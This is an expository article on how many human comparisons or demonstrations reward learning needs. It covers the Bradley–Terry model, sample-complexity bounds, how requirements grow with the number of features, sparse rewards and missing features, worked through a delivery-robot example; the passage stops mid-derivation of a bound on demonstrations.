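# How much data reward learning needs: the effect of feature count and of interchangeable reward functions

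## Reward functions, features and what counts as enough data

Reward learning means inferring what a person wants from data they supply, and expressing it as a reward function. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome, or to each step of behaviour, with higher numbers for better ones. The data are usually comparisons, where someone picks the better of two options, or demonstrations, where someone carries out the task. Engineers can then use reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods that improve a program's behaviour by trial and error, to train a system that scores highly on the reward function. People's time is the main expense, so much of the theory is about how many comparisons or demonstrations are enough.

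### Why learn a reward instead of writing one

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A reward for either would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

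Even a careful designer leaves things out of a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and her reward handles both. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless output, so the reward for crossing lava is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. A learned reward can fail in the same way if nobody's comparisons involve lava, because the learner then has no evidence about it. But learning the reward spares Alice from having to put everything she cares about into a formula.

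The same reasoning applies to language models, which pick up harmful and biased patterns of speech from their training text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant remedy. In RLHF, developers train a reward model on human judgments, then use it to train the language model. The method suits judgments that people make easily but struggle to formalise.

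Learning a reward function avoids having to specify it by hand, but it requires enough data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists the amount of feedback first among five challenges. According to the paper, a learner with unlimited data from the right distribution and a large enough model could find the correct reward function, in the extreme case by storing a lookup table. The paper leaves open whether a reward model can become accurate enough with the amount of data that people can label within a realistic budget. A system that has already learned concepts such as fairness or cooperation might need little feedback to connect them to a reward. But a system without human inductive biases might generalise in ways no person would, and then more labels alone may not help. Accuracy matters because a reward model that captures most of an objective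 but misses part of it can lead an agent to degenerate behaviour.

The amount of human labelling varies widely. In one set of simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues asked human raters 700 questions per task, each taking roughly three to five seconds, for a total of under an hour per task. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, suggests 100,000 to 500,000 labelled pairs at $2–5 per comparison. The total would be $200,000 to $2.5 million, or more if the price is per annotator, since the handbook assigns three annotators to each pair. It cites no source for its figures, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

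### States, actions and return

The standard setting for RL is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, for a delivery robot its position, its battery level and the people nearby. It takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. If the agent receives reward r₀ at the first step, r₁ at the next and so on, its return is

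r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now adds about 5.9 to the return. For a task that ends after a fixed number of steps, γ can simply be 1. The value of a policy is its average return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

A feature is a measurable property of an outcome on which the reward may depend. Write φ for the list of d feature values. A linear reward is a weighted sum of them,

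r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d, or w·φ for short,

so learning the reward means learning d weights. A sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, which means that the return of a whole trip depends only on the d (discounted) feature totals of the trip. Linearity is less of a restriction than it looks, because the features themselves can be complicated. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat a language model's reward as linear in the features that remain when one removes the last layer of the pre-trained network. They say openly that this is a simplification, since in practice engineers go on training the features too.

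A parcel delivery robot's trips can be scored on d = 4 features: time in tens of minutes, energy in tenths of the battery, noise from 0 to 5, and distance from people in metres. If the customer's true weights are w = (−2, −1, −1, +1), a route through the park with features (3, 2, 1, 4) has a reward of −6 − 2 − 1 + 4 = −5. A route along the street with features (2, 2, 2, 2) has a reward of −6. The customer prefers the park by a margin of 1, where the margin is the difference in true reward between two compared options.

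### Comparisons and demonstrations

People do not answer consistently when the margin is small. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The difference between the park and the street is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and the customer picks the park about 73 times in 100. If the difference were 3, the figure would be about 95, and if it were 0, the figure would be 50. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins, a comparison Christiano and colleagues also draw.

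With a linear reward, R(A) − R(B) equals w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), so comparing options A and B gives information only about the features on which they differ. The learner fits the model by maximum likelihood, searching for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

The model is an assumption about people, and it can be wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that comparison data come from many sources, none of which is guaranteed to have an underlying score. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. With this adjustment, the 0.73 above becomes 0.71, and the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the margin.

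Demonstrations are the older kind of data. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, which it assumes are optimal or nearly so. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for learning the reward rather than copying the demonstrator's actions, because a reward can train a new policy in an environment with different dynamics, where copied actions may no longer make sense. Maximum-entropy IRL, a popular version, extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to all possible trajectories and makes the probability of each trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return. If the robot could also take a riverside route worth −9, a human courier would demonstrate the park with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁹), or about 0.72.

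Whether to collect demonstrations or comparisons depends largely on what people can do. A demonstration can provide more information, because the person chooses among all possible courses of action rather than between two. But that person has to be able to perform the task, and few people can control a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own. Comparing two short clips of its movement is much easier. Leike and colleagues base their whole research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, though they concede exceptions such as questions with a yes-or-no answer.

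### Sample complexity

No finite data set guarantees a good reward function, because the answers might happen to be unrepresentative. The theory therefore uses two tolerances, the largest acceptable error, ε, and the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. Sample complexity is the number of data points that suffices to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, suppose error is the share of new comparisons that the learned reward function gets wrong, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If n comparisons are enough and a hundred companies each collect n independently, about 99 or more of them can expect a reward function that mispredicts at most 5% of new comparisons.

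*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) calls a class of rewards efficiently learnable if this number grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features. An upper bound shows that some method succeeds with a given number of samples, while a lower bound gives a number below which no method can succeed. We know roughly how many samples a problem needs only when the two bounds are close.

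The "error" in this definition could mean several things. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the notion of error in RL depends on the goal. Researchers pursue at least four goals in reward learning, and a sample size that is ample for one may be far too small for another.

### Four goals for a learned reward

Weight recovery means learning weights ŵ that are close to the true weights w, usually in Euclidean distance. It is the natural goal for someone who wants to inspect the reward or reuse it in a new environment.

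In comparison prediction, the learned reward must correctly rank the two options in each new pair. Ge and colleagues judge the ranking by the true reward rather than by a customer's next noisy answer, so a learner gets no credit for predicting the customer's mistakes. The result depends on which pairs count as new, because a reward might do very well on pairs like those in its training data and badly on others.

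Policy ranking requires the learned reward to order all policies by value the same way the true reward does, or at least to order correctly every pair whose values differ by more than ε. Someone choosing between several finished systems needs this.

The low-regret criterion concerns only the final policy. Regret is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy chosen using the learned reward, with both values measured by the true reward. In work on agents that learn while acting, "regret" often means the running total of such losses, but here it means a single difference. Zhu and colleagues judge a reward model by regret because they consider its main use to be training a policy.

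The delivery robot example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that the learned weights are ŵ = (−0.5, 0, −0.5, +0.5), which give time far too little weight and energy none, and that each of the three routes represents a policy.

| Route | Time | Energy | Noise | Distance | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| Street | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −6 | −1 |
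| Riverside | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −9 | −0.5 |

ŵ fails at weight recovery because it is about 1.9 away from w, and the true vector is only about 2.6 long. Yet the margin between park and street is 1 under both sets of weights, so both predict that customers will choose the park 73% of the time. A company could collect a million comparisons of those two routes without finding evidence against ŵ. If 98 of every 100 new comparisons are between park and street and the other two are between street and riverside, the learned reward gets 98% of them right, and its 2% error rate is below ε = 0.05. Policy ranking fails because ŵ puts the riverside above the street. Regret is zero because the park ranks highest under both sets of weights, so the robot still takes the best route.

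If the park is closed, the robot takes the riverside route, worth −9, instead of the street, worth −6. Its regret rises from 0 to 3, although neither the reward nor the data has changed. Low regret in one environment therefore doesn't guarantee low regret in another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows more generally that for any reward function, there is another whose differences from it don't matter under one set of environment dynamics, but which orders policies very differently under another set.

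Weight recovery is the most demanding of the four, and success at it carries over to the rest. If ŵ lies within ε of w and no route has a feature list longer than L, the learned reward for any route is off by at most εL. A robot that takes the route with the highest learned reward can lose at most εL from overrating that route and another εL from underrating the best one, so its regret is at most 2εL. In the example, L is about 7.7, for the riverside route, so weights within 0.05 of the truth would keep the regret to at most 0.77. Since the true rewards of the three routes are at least 1 apart, the regret would then be zero. The same bound puts all three routes in the right order. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that an estimation error flips a pair only when it exceeds the margin, so pairs with a smaller margin could still be reversed.

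Accurate prediction, however, does not guarantee that the learner knows the weights. Some of this ignorance is harmless, because several reward functions can be equivalent and the learner need not tell them apart. But Ge and colleagues prove that a learner can predict perfectly and still know nothing about the weights, which is not always harmless. For example, if a customer compares only pairs of routes in which one is faster, cheaper, quieter and further from people than the other, every sensible set of weights gives the same answers. The learner then predicts every such comparison correctly but learns nothing about how the customer trades time against noise, however many pairs it sees. The proof assumes that customers never make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they sometimes choose the worse route, and how often they do so would give some information about the difference in reward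 between the routes, and so about the weights.

Zhu and colleagues have a comparable result for regret, in a problem with four actions and three features. The true rewards of the actions are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so the fourth is best. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between the first and second actions, and one is between the second and third. Although the second action is much worse than the third, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a probability of about 0.27 of being preferred in that one comparison. When it is preferred, the maximum-likelihood fit gives a positive weight to a feature whose true weight is negative, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward picks the first or second action, for a regret of at least 1. The average regret therefore stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, even though the fit becomes more accurate on the first two actions.

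Nobody would plan a data set like that, and the example shows only part of how noise and coverage change the amount of data needed. The data set has enough answers in total but too few about one particular comparison. A more cautious policy learned from the same n answers, which penalizes actions that the data barely cover, has regret of at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

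## How data needs grow with the number of features when people compare options

Zhu and colleagues' example has only three features. More features mean more weights to learn, and the number of comparisons needed usually rises in proportion. The rate of increase depends on the goal and on how consistently people answer. The simplest case is a customer who never makes a mistake.

### Each answer puts the weights on one side of a hyperplane

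Suppose the delivery robot's customer always picks the route with the higher true reward. Because the reward is linear, she picks route A over route B exactly when

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0.

Let x be the difference φ(A) − φ(B). For the park and the street, x = (3, 2, 1, 4) − (2, 2, 2, 2) = (1, 0, −1, 2). When she picks the park, the learner can conclude that w₁ − w₃ + 2w₄ is positive. The weight vectors for which this sum is exactly zero form a hyperplane, the four-dimensional equivalent of a line on a page or a flat sheet in a room. The hyperplane passes through the origin at a right angle to x and divides the possible weight vectors into two halves, and her answer shows which half contains w.

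If she then picks the street over the riverside, x is (−3, −1, 1, −3), and w must also lie on the positive side of a second hyperplane. The faulty weights from the earlier example, (−0.5, 0, −0.5, +0.5), agree with the first answer but give −0.5 for the second pair, so the second answer rules them out. After n answers, the remaining possible weights lie in the overlap of n half-spaces. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) choose each comparison to remove as much of this region's volume as possible.

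Doubling every weight changes none of these answers, so noise-free comparisons can reveal only the direction of w, not its length. Ge and colleagues therefore require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With two features, say speed and quiet, that leaves one unknown, the share p of the weight that goes to speed. If route A is one unit faster and route B is one unit quieter, a customer who picks A must have p above 1/2. If B is three units quieter instead, picking A means p > 3(1 − p), so p is above 3/4. Each comparison sets a threshold, and the answer shows whether p is above or below it.

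### The fewest answers that could be enough

A set of n yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2ⁿ ways, so it can single out at most 2ⁿ different estimates. Suppose each of d weights lies between 0 and 1, and the learner has to place each one in the correct interval of width ε. There are (1/ε)ᵈ combinations of intervals. The learner therefore needs 2ⁿ to be at least (1/ε)ᵈ, or

n ≥ d·log₂(1/ε).

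At ε = 0.1, learning each weight takes log₂10 ≈ 3.3 answers, or about 33 answers for d = 10 and 332 for d = 100. By this count, halving ε adds only one answer per weight.

Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, prove a general version. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of candidates needed to have one within ε of every possible truth. A learner that can ask any yes-or-no question needs exactly log₂N(ε) questions, rounded up, to always get within ε of the truth. The theorem holds for any measure of distance. With Euclidean distance and weight vectors of length at most 1, N(ε) lies between (1/ε)ᵈ and (3/ε)ᵈ, so ten features at ε = 0.1 take between about 33 and 49 questions. Letting the learner fail half the time reduces the theorem's lower bound by only one question.

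The minimum of d·log₂(1/ε) assumes that the learner can ask any yes-or-no question. "Is your weight on noise above 0.5?" would be an efficient question, but people mostly can't answer it. Comparisons are a narrower kind of question, so learning from them may take more than the minimum. It certainly takes more if the whole list of comparisons is fixed in advance. In the example with speed and quiet, ten fixed comparisons have ten thresholds, which cut the range of p into 11 pieces rather than 1,024. With three features, n planes through the origin cut the space of weights into at most n² − n + 2 regions, or 92 for ten comparisons. To get near the minimum, the learner has to choose each comparison based on the previous answers, so that it splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half.

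An answer also carries a full bit of information only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the learner was already 99% sure of the answer, it gains about 0.08 bits on average.

### Predicting comparisons nobody has asked about yet

Often nobody chooses the pairs so carefully. They come from whatever routes or responses happen to arise, and the goal is to predict the customer's choice on further pairs of the same sort. Ge and colleagues observe that, without noise, this is a standard problem in learning theory. Each difference vector x is now a point, and w defines a hyperplane that separates the points where she prefers the first option from the points where she prefers the second. Learning to predict her choices means learning on which side of an unknown hyperplane a new point falls. For this they use a bound of the form

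n = C·(d + log(1/δ))/ε,

where C is a constant and the logarithm is natural. Here ε is the share of new pairs that the learner may mispredict, and the bound holds for any distribution of pairs, as long as the new ones come from the same distribution as the old.

Setting C = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05 gives (10 + 3)/0.05, or about 260 comparisons, for d = 10 and about 2,060 for d = 100. The value C = 1 is only illustrative, and a real guarantee could require several times as many comparisons. The ratio is more informative, with ten times as many features requiring about eight times as much data rather than ten, because the part of the formula that depends on δ stays the same.

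A rough argument shows where the 1/ε comes from. If a candidate weight vector mispredicts more than a share ε of pairs, it mispredicts each random comparison with probability above ε. The chance that it fits all n comparisons is therefore below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). With N candidates, the chance that any such vector fits all n comparisons is at most N·e^(−εn), which drops to δ when n reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. If N is the (1/ε)ᵈ combinations counted earlier, ln N is d·ln(1/ε), and the result is nearly the formula above, with an extra factor of ln(1/ε) on d.

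Ge and colleagues credit their bound to a 1989 paper by Blumer and others, but that classical result includes the extra factor. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) explains that the classical result covers any learner that picks a rule consistent with the data, and that a bound covering all such learners needs the factor in general. Bousquet and colleagues prove that the factor is unnecessary for the support vector machine, which picks the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest data points. So Ge and colleagues' formula is right if the learner chooses well among the weights that fit. With the extra factor and the same C = 1, ten features would take about 660 comparisons instead of 260.

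No method can improve on the order d/ε for every distribution of pairs. In one example, 80% of comparisons concern a single pair whose answer is obvious, and the other 20% are spread evenly over d rare pairs, each of which depends on a different feature that the customer might like or dislike. Until the learner has seen at least half of the rare pairs, it must guess on at least 10% of all comparisons. It gets about half of those guesses wrong, so its error is at least 5%. Each rare pair appears on average once in 5d comparisons, so the number of comparisons needed to get below that error grows in proportion to d.

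For ten features, the information limit at ε = 0.05 is about 43 answers, far fewer than 260. ε is the precision of the weights in the first figure and the share of wrong predictions in the second, but most of the gap comes from using random pairs. Once a learner predicts 95% of these pairs correctly, 19 answers in 20 only confirm its predictions.

### Noisy answers and the d/n rate

When the margin is 1, the Bradley–Terry customer picks the worse of two routes 27 times in 100, so each answer gives at most 0.16 bits about which route is better. The learner can no longer discard half of the possible weights after each answer, because the true weights might be in that half. It has to fit the weights by maximum likelihood instead. But the learner can now infer the length of w, as well as its direction, from how often she makes mistakes.

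A simple case shows how the error grows with the number of features, d. Suppose each of n comparisons is between two options that differ by one unit in a single feature, and each feature gets n/d comparisons. The squared error of a weight estimated from m noisy answers is about c/m for some constant c, so each weight has a squared error of about c·d/n. The predicted margin for a new pair of the same kind has the same squared error, because it depends on only one weight. The squared errors of all d weights add up to about c·d²/n.

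Researchers usually state the result in terms of the first quantity. They take the pairs in the data, compute the difference between the learned margin and the true margin for each, square it and average:

‖ŵ − w‖²_Σ = average over the compared pairs of ((ŵ − w)·x)².

The square root of this is the data-weighted norm of the error. Σ is the matrix that records how much, and in which directions, the compared pairs differ. An error in the weights counts for a lot if it affects many of the compared pairs and for nothing if it affects none. The faulty weights above are wrong by (1.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5), and their plain squared error is 3.75. They give exactly the right margin between the park and the street, but the margin between the street and the riverside is off by 3.5. If 98% of the comparisons are between the park and the street and 2% are between the street and the riverside, the data-weighted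 squared error is 0.02 × 3.5², or about 0.25. If all the comparisons are between the park and the street, it is zero.

Zhu and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model, the maximum-likelihood weights have a data-weighted squared error of at most

C·(d + log(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, a typical error of 0.1 in the margin (0.01 when squared) takes about 1,300 comparisons for ten features and 10,300 for a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. In the noise-free case, halving the share of wrong predictions takes only twice as many.

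Their result generalises an earlier one in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), which studies d items that have no features, only an unknown score each, so in effect every item is its own feature. Shah and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood achieves a data-weighted squared error of order d/n, and that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. For plain squared distance, no method can beat order d²/n, in line with the simple calculation above. For 100 items and 10,000 comparisons, d/n is 0.01 and d²/n is 1. The first error is small enough for a company that wants to predict further comparisons, but a company that wants to inspect the scores themselves needs far more data. Shah and colleagues also find that asking people for numerical ratings instead changes only the constants, not how the error depends on the number of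 items and answers.

Annotators often rank several responses at once. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, but there are only 24 possible orders, so a ranking contains at most 4.6 bits, less than the six bits that six independent comparisons could provide. OpenAI split such rankings into separate pairs when it trained InstructGPT, an early language model that followed instructions. Zhu and colleagues prove that the d/n rate, with n now counting rankings, holds both for this method and for fitting the probability of the whole ranking. Fitting the whole ranking makes better use of the data because its estimates vary less in large samples.

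The constant C can be very large. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, it includes a factor of 1/γ², where γ = 1/(2 + e^−LB + e^LB), L is the largest possible length of a feature vector and B is the largest possible length of the weight vector. This factor is about 26 when LB is 1 and about 490 when LB is 3. For the delivery robot, whose longest feature vector is 7.7 and whose true weights have length 2.6, it is around 6 × 10¹⁷. The guarantee still holds there, but it is no use for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

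Shah and colleagues show that the error of even the best method grows without limit as the range of allowed scores widens, because it is hard to distinguish one very likely outcome from another. When two options' scores differ by 5, the customer picks the worse one about once in 150 comparisons, and when they differ by 6, about once in 400. Telling these differences apart takes hundreds of answers, although one or two are enough to rank the pair. Ranking is instead hard when the scores are very close, and Ge and colleagues prove that for some distributions this makes efficient learning impossible.

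### When only a few features matter

A phone has hundreds of attributes, but a buyer may decide on price, camera and interface alone. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, use this example to motivate the study of sparse rewards, in which only k of the d weights differ from zero and the learner doesn't know which. They prove that the best achievable data-weighted squared error is then of order

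(k/n)·log(d/k)

instead of d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, k·ln(d/k) is about 46, so the number of comparisons falls by a factor of about 22. If the ordinary rate called for 100,000 comparisons, the sparse rate would call for about 4,600, with all constants set to 1.

The logarithm comes from having to find out which features matter. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000, so identifying the right set takes about 78 yes-or-no answers. Finding the ten weights to within 0.1 takes another 33, for a total of about 111. Finding all thousand weights to the same precision would take about 3,320.

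The method that achieves the best rate has to fit a separate model for each of those 2.6 × 10²³ choices. In practice, engineers instead add an ℓ₁ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues show that this achieves (k/n)·log d, which is almost as good, if the data vary enough along every small group of features. Without that condition, they can guarantee only the square root, √((k/n)·log d), which shrinks much more slowly as n grows. With constants at 1, this weaker guarantee is better than d/n only up to about 14,500 comparisons in the example, so the case for sparsity is strongest when data are scarce.

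The experiments are consistent with this. The first set used simulated customers with d = 100 features, whose answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, and repeated each setting 20 times. The penalised method had a lower error than plain maximum likelihood, and the gap widened as the share of relevant features fell. It was also more efficient at every sample size tested, especially the small ones.

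The researchers then trained reward models on human comparisons of text. In one experiment they froze Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and trained only a final layer on its 2,048 features. The ℓ₁ penalty raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by at least 3%. On rm-static, a data set of 76,300 comparisons between machine-written responses, the fitted model kept about 92 features (4.5%) when n was 800 and about 154 (7.5%) when n was 3,200. At n = 800, the ordinary ratio d/n is above 2.5, which gives no guarantee, while the sparse ratio, with k = 92, is about 0.36.

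But these counts don't show that people's preferences depend on 92 features, or on 154. Yao and colleagues set the penalty to shrink as 1/√n, as their theory recommends, and a weaker penalty keeps more features. The results also don't prove that the true weights are sparse. With fewer comparisons than features, a model can fit its training answers too closely, and almost any restraint on the weights may help prevent that.

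In a second experiment, they trained the whole network but applied the penalty only to the last layer. They used SHP, a data set of responses written by people, as well as rm-static. The models correctly predicted the following percentages of held-out comparisons:

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, with penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
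| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points are consistent but probably somewhat inflated. The researchers tried 13 penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest average accuracy over three or five runs. Picking the best of 13 noisy results tends to produce a small gain even if the penalty does nothing. The experiment with the frozen network is better evidence because a formula set the penalty strength in advance.

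### What counts as a feature in a neural network

For a frozen network, d is the width of the layer that feeds the reward, which is 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B. The effective number of features may be smaller. The lower bound that Yao and colleagues prove depends on the number of independent directions in which the compared pairs differ, which is at most d. For example, if every faster route in the data also uses less energy in exact proportion, time and energy count as one feature. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually occupy only a low-dimensional part of the available space.

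When developers train the whole network, as they usually do, there is no fixed list of features φ to count. If every parameter of Llama-3.2-1B counted as a feature, d would be about a billion. With 76,300 comparisons, d/n would then be over 13,000, and the theory would give no useful guarantee. Yet the model predicts about two thirds of new comparisons correctly. Those 76,300 answers contain at most 76,300 bits, less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per parameter. Nearly everything the reward model can do must therefore come from its pre-training on text, and the comparisons mostly select and adjust features that are already there.

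The table above also suggests that better features helped more than a better way of weighting them. Without the penalty, replacing the 1B model with the 3B model on the same comparisons raised accuracy by 1.6 points on rm-static and 2.1 on SHP. These gains are larger than those from adding the penalty to either model, though the larger model differs in other ways too.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a linear reward and derives a regret bound that depends on the network's architecture. The bound is tighter when people's preferences are clear, meaning that the best option's chance of winning a comparison is well away from one half. This improvement comes from the quality of the answers and also applies to other learners.

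Learning a reward without a fixed list of features takes more data. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues write in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that some methods for learning from demonstrations need a highly structured reward, such as one that is linear in predefined features, while less structured methods need a tremendous amount of data. Pre-training avoids this problem only if the features it produces include the ones people care about.

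### When a relevant feature is missing

Suppose the delivery customer also dislikes road crossings, with a true weight of −3 for each, but the robot's designers never listed crossings as a feature. Two routes with the same time, energy, noise and distance from people then get the same learned reward, even if one has no crossings and the other has five, which makes their true rewards differ by 15. More comparisons wouldn't help the robot tell the routes apart, because no choice of the four weights can give them different rewards.

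A missing feature can also distort the weights of the others. Suppose the company collects its data in the city centre, where the number of crossings on a route always equals its noise score. The learner will attribute the customer's dislike of crossings to noise, and as the data grow, its weight on noise will approach −4 instead of −1. This weight predicts choices in the centre well. In the suburbs, however, the robot might have to choose between two otherwise equal routes, a quiet one with a noise score of 1 and four crossings, and a louder one with a score of 3 and no crossings. Noise and crossings together contribute −13 to the true reward of the quiet route and −3 to that of the louder one. The learned reward gives −4 for the quiet route and −12 for the louder one, so the robot takes the wrong route. More data from the centre would only make the −4 more precise, and mixing in comparisons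 from the suburbs would produce a compromise weight that suits neither district.

The total error is therefore the error of the best possible weights for the listed features plus the error from having only n comparisons. More comparisons reduce only the second part, at the d/n rate.

Even getting close to the best available weights takes more data when no candidate is perfect. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose set of candidate rules doesn't contain the true one. Such a learner can aim only to do nearly as well as the best candidate, and ε now measures the shortfall. The classical guarantee is of order d/ε² instead of d/ε. Because every candidate makes mistakes, the learner can no longer eliminate one after a single contradiction. It has to tell an error rate of, say, 10% from one of 15%,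 and the number of comparisons needed to detect a gap of ε grows as 1/ε². With ten features, ε = δ = 0.05 and the constant again at 1, the requirement rises from 260 comparisons to about 5,200.

Ben-David and colleagues show that the amount of data needed falls back to order 1/ε if each question has a single fixed answer and any two candidate rules disagree on only a limited number of inputs. Linear rewards over continuous features don't meet the second condition, because two different weightings disagree on infinitely many pairs. For candidate sets like this, an earlier result they cite shows that the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

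A better set of features can correct the first part of the error. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* notes that designers usually code the features by hand, and that a poorly chosen set can lead to reward models that misrepresent the user's preferences. It proposes learning both the features and their weights from comparisons.

A simpler precaution is to list many candidate features and rely on sparsity to discard the useless ones. At the ordinary d/n rate, going from 1,000 candidates to 2,000 doubles the number of comparisons required. At the sparse rate with k = 10, it raises the number by only about 15%, because k·ln(d/k) goes from 46 to 53. The extra comparisons are worthwhile if one of the added features, such as the number of road crossings, turns out to matter, though somebody still has to record that feature for each route.

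## How data needs grow when the learner watches demonstrations

A comparison between two routes gives the learner at most one bit of information. A single demonstrated trip shows how much time, energy, noise and distance from people the courier accepted, so learning about more features may not require more trips. The number of demonstrations needed depends mostly on whether the learner has to infer the courier's reward or only match her performance.

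### Matching the expert's averages

Doing as well as the expert is the easier aim, and Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it doesn't require her reward. They assume that the reward is linear and define the feature expectations of a policy π as the average discounted total of each feature when an agent follows π:

μ(π) = average of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

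A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are a list of d numbers, and its value is w·μ(π), where w is the list of reward weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

Suppose the courier goes through the park on three trips out of four and along the street on the fourth. Her averages are 2.75 for time, 2 for energy, 1.25 for noise and 3.5 for distance from people. A robot that picks the park with probability 3/4 and the street otherwise has the same averages. Both earn an average of −5.25 per trip under the true weights and −0.25 under the faulty weights from earlier. The robot therefore earns as much as she does on average, even if nobody finds out which weights are hers.

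An approximate match is enough. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the vector w has length at most 1, so the difference in value between the two policies can't exceed the Euclidean distance between their feature expectations. A robot whose feature expectations lie within ε of the courier's therefore earns a return within ε of hers.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and finds the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list, and finds new weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list. It repeats these steps until no weights give her an advantage of more than ε over every listed policy. Some mixture of the listed policies then has averages within ε of hers. The robot carries out a mixture by drawing one policy at random before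 each trip and following it throughout.

The weights that the algorithm tries as it runs may differ from the expert's. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the researchers judged by eye that the program reproduced every style. In one style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, but the weights behind the learned policy gave collisions a slightly positive value and penalised the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left.

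### How many demonstrations the averages take

The learner doesn't know the expert's true averages and has to estimate them from m demonstrations. Each demonstration provides one reading of every feature's discounted total. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 at each step, its total multiplied by 1 − γ also lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent readings strays from the truth, then says that the estimate for one feature is off by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2τ²m). The probability that at least one of d estimates is off by more than τ is at most d times as large. It falls to δ when

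m = ln(2d/δ) / (2τ²).

So far the number of features matters only through a logarithm. But Abbeel and Ng need the whole list of estimates to lie within ε/2 of the truth in Euclidean distance, and d errors of size τ can add up to a distance of √d·τ. They therefore set τ to (1 − γ)ε/(2√d), which gives

m ≥ 2d/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2d/δ).

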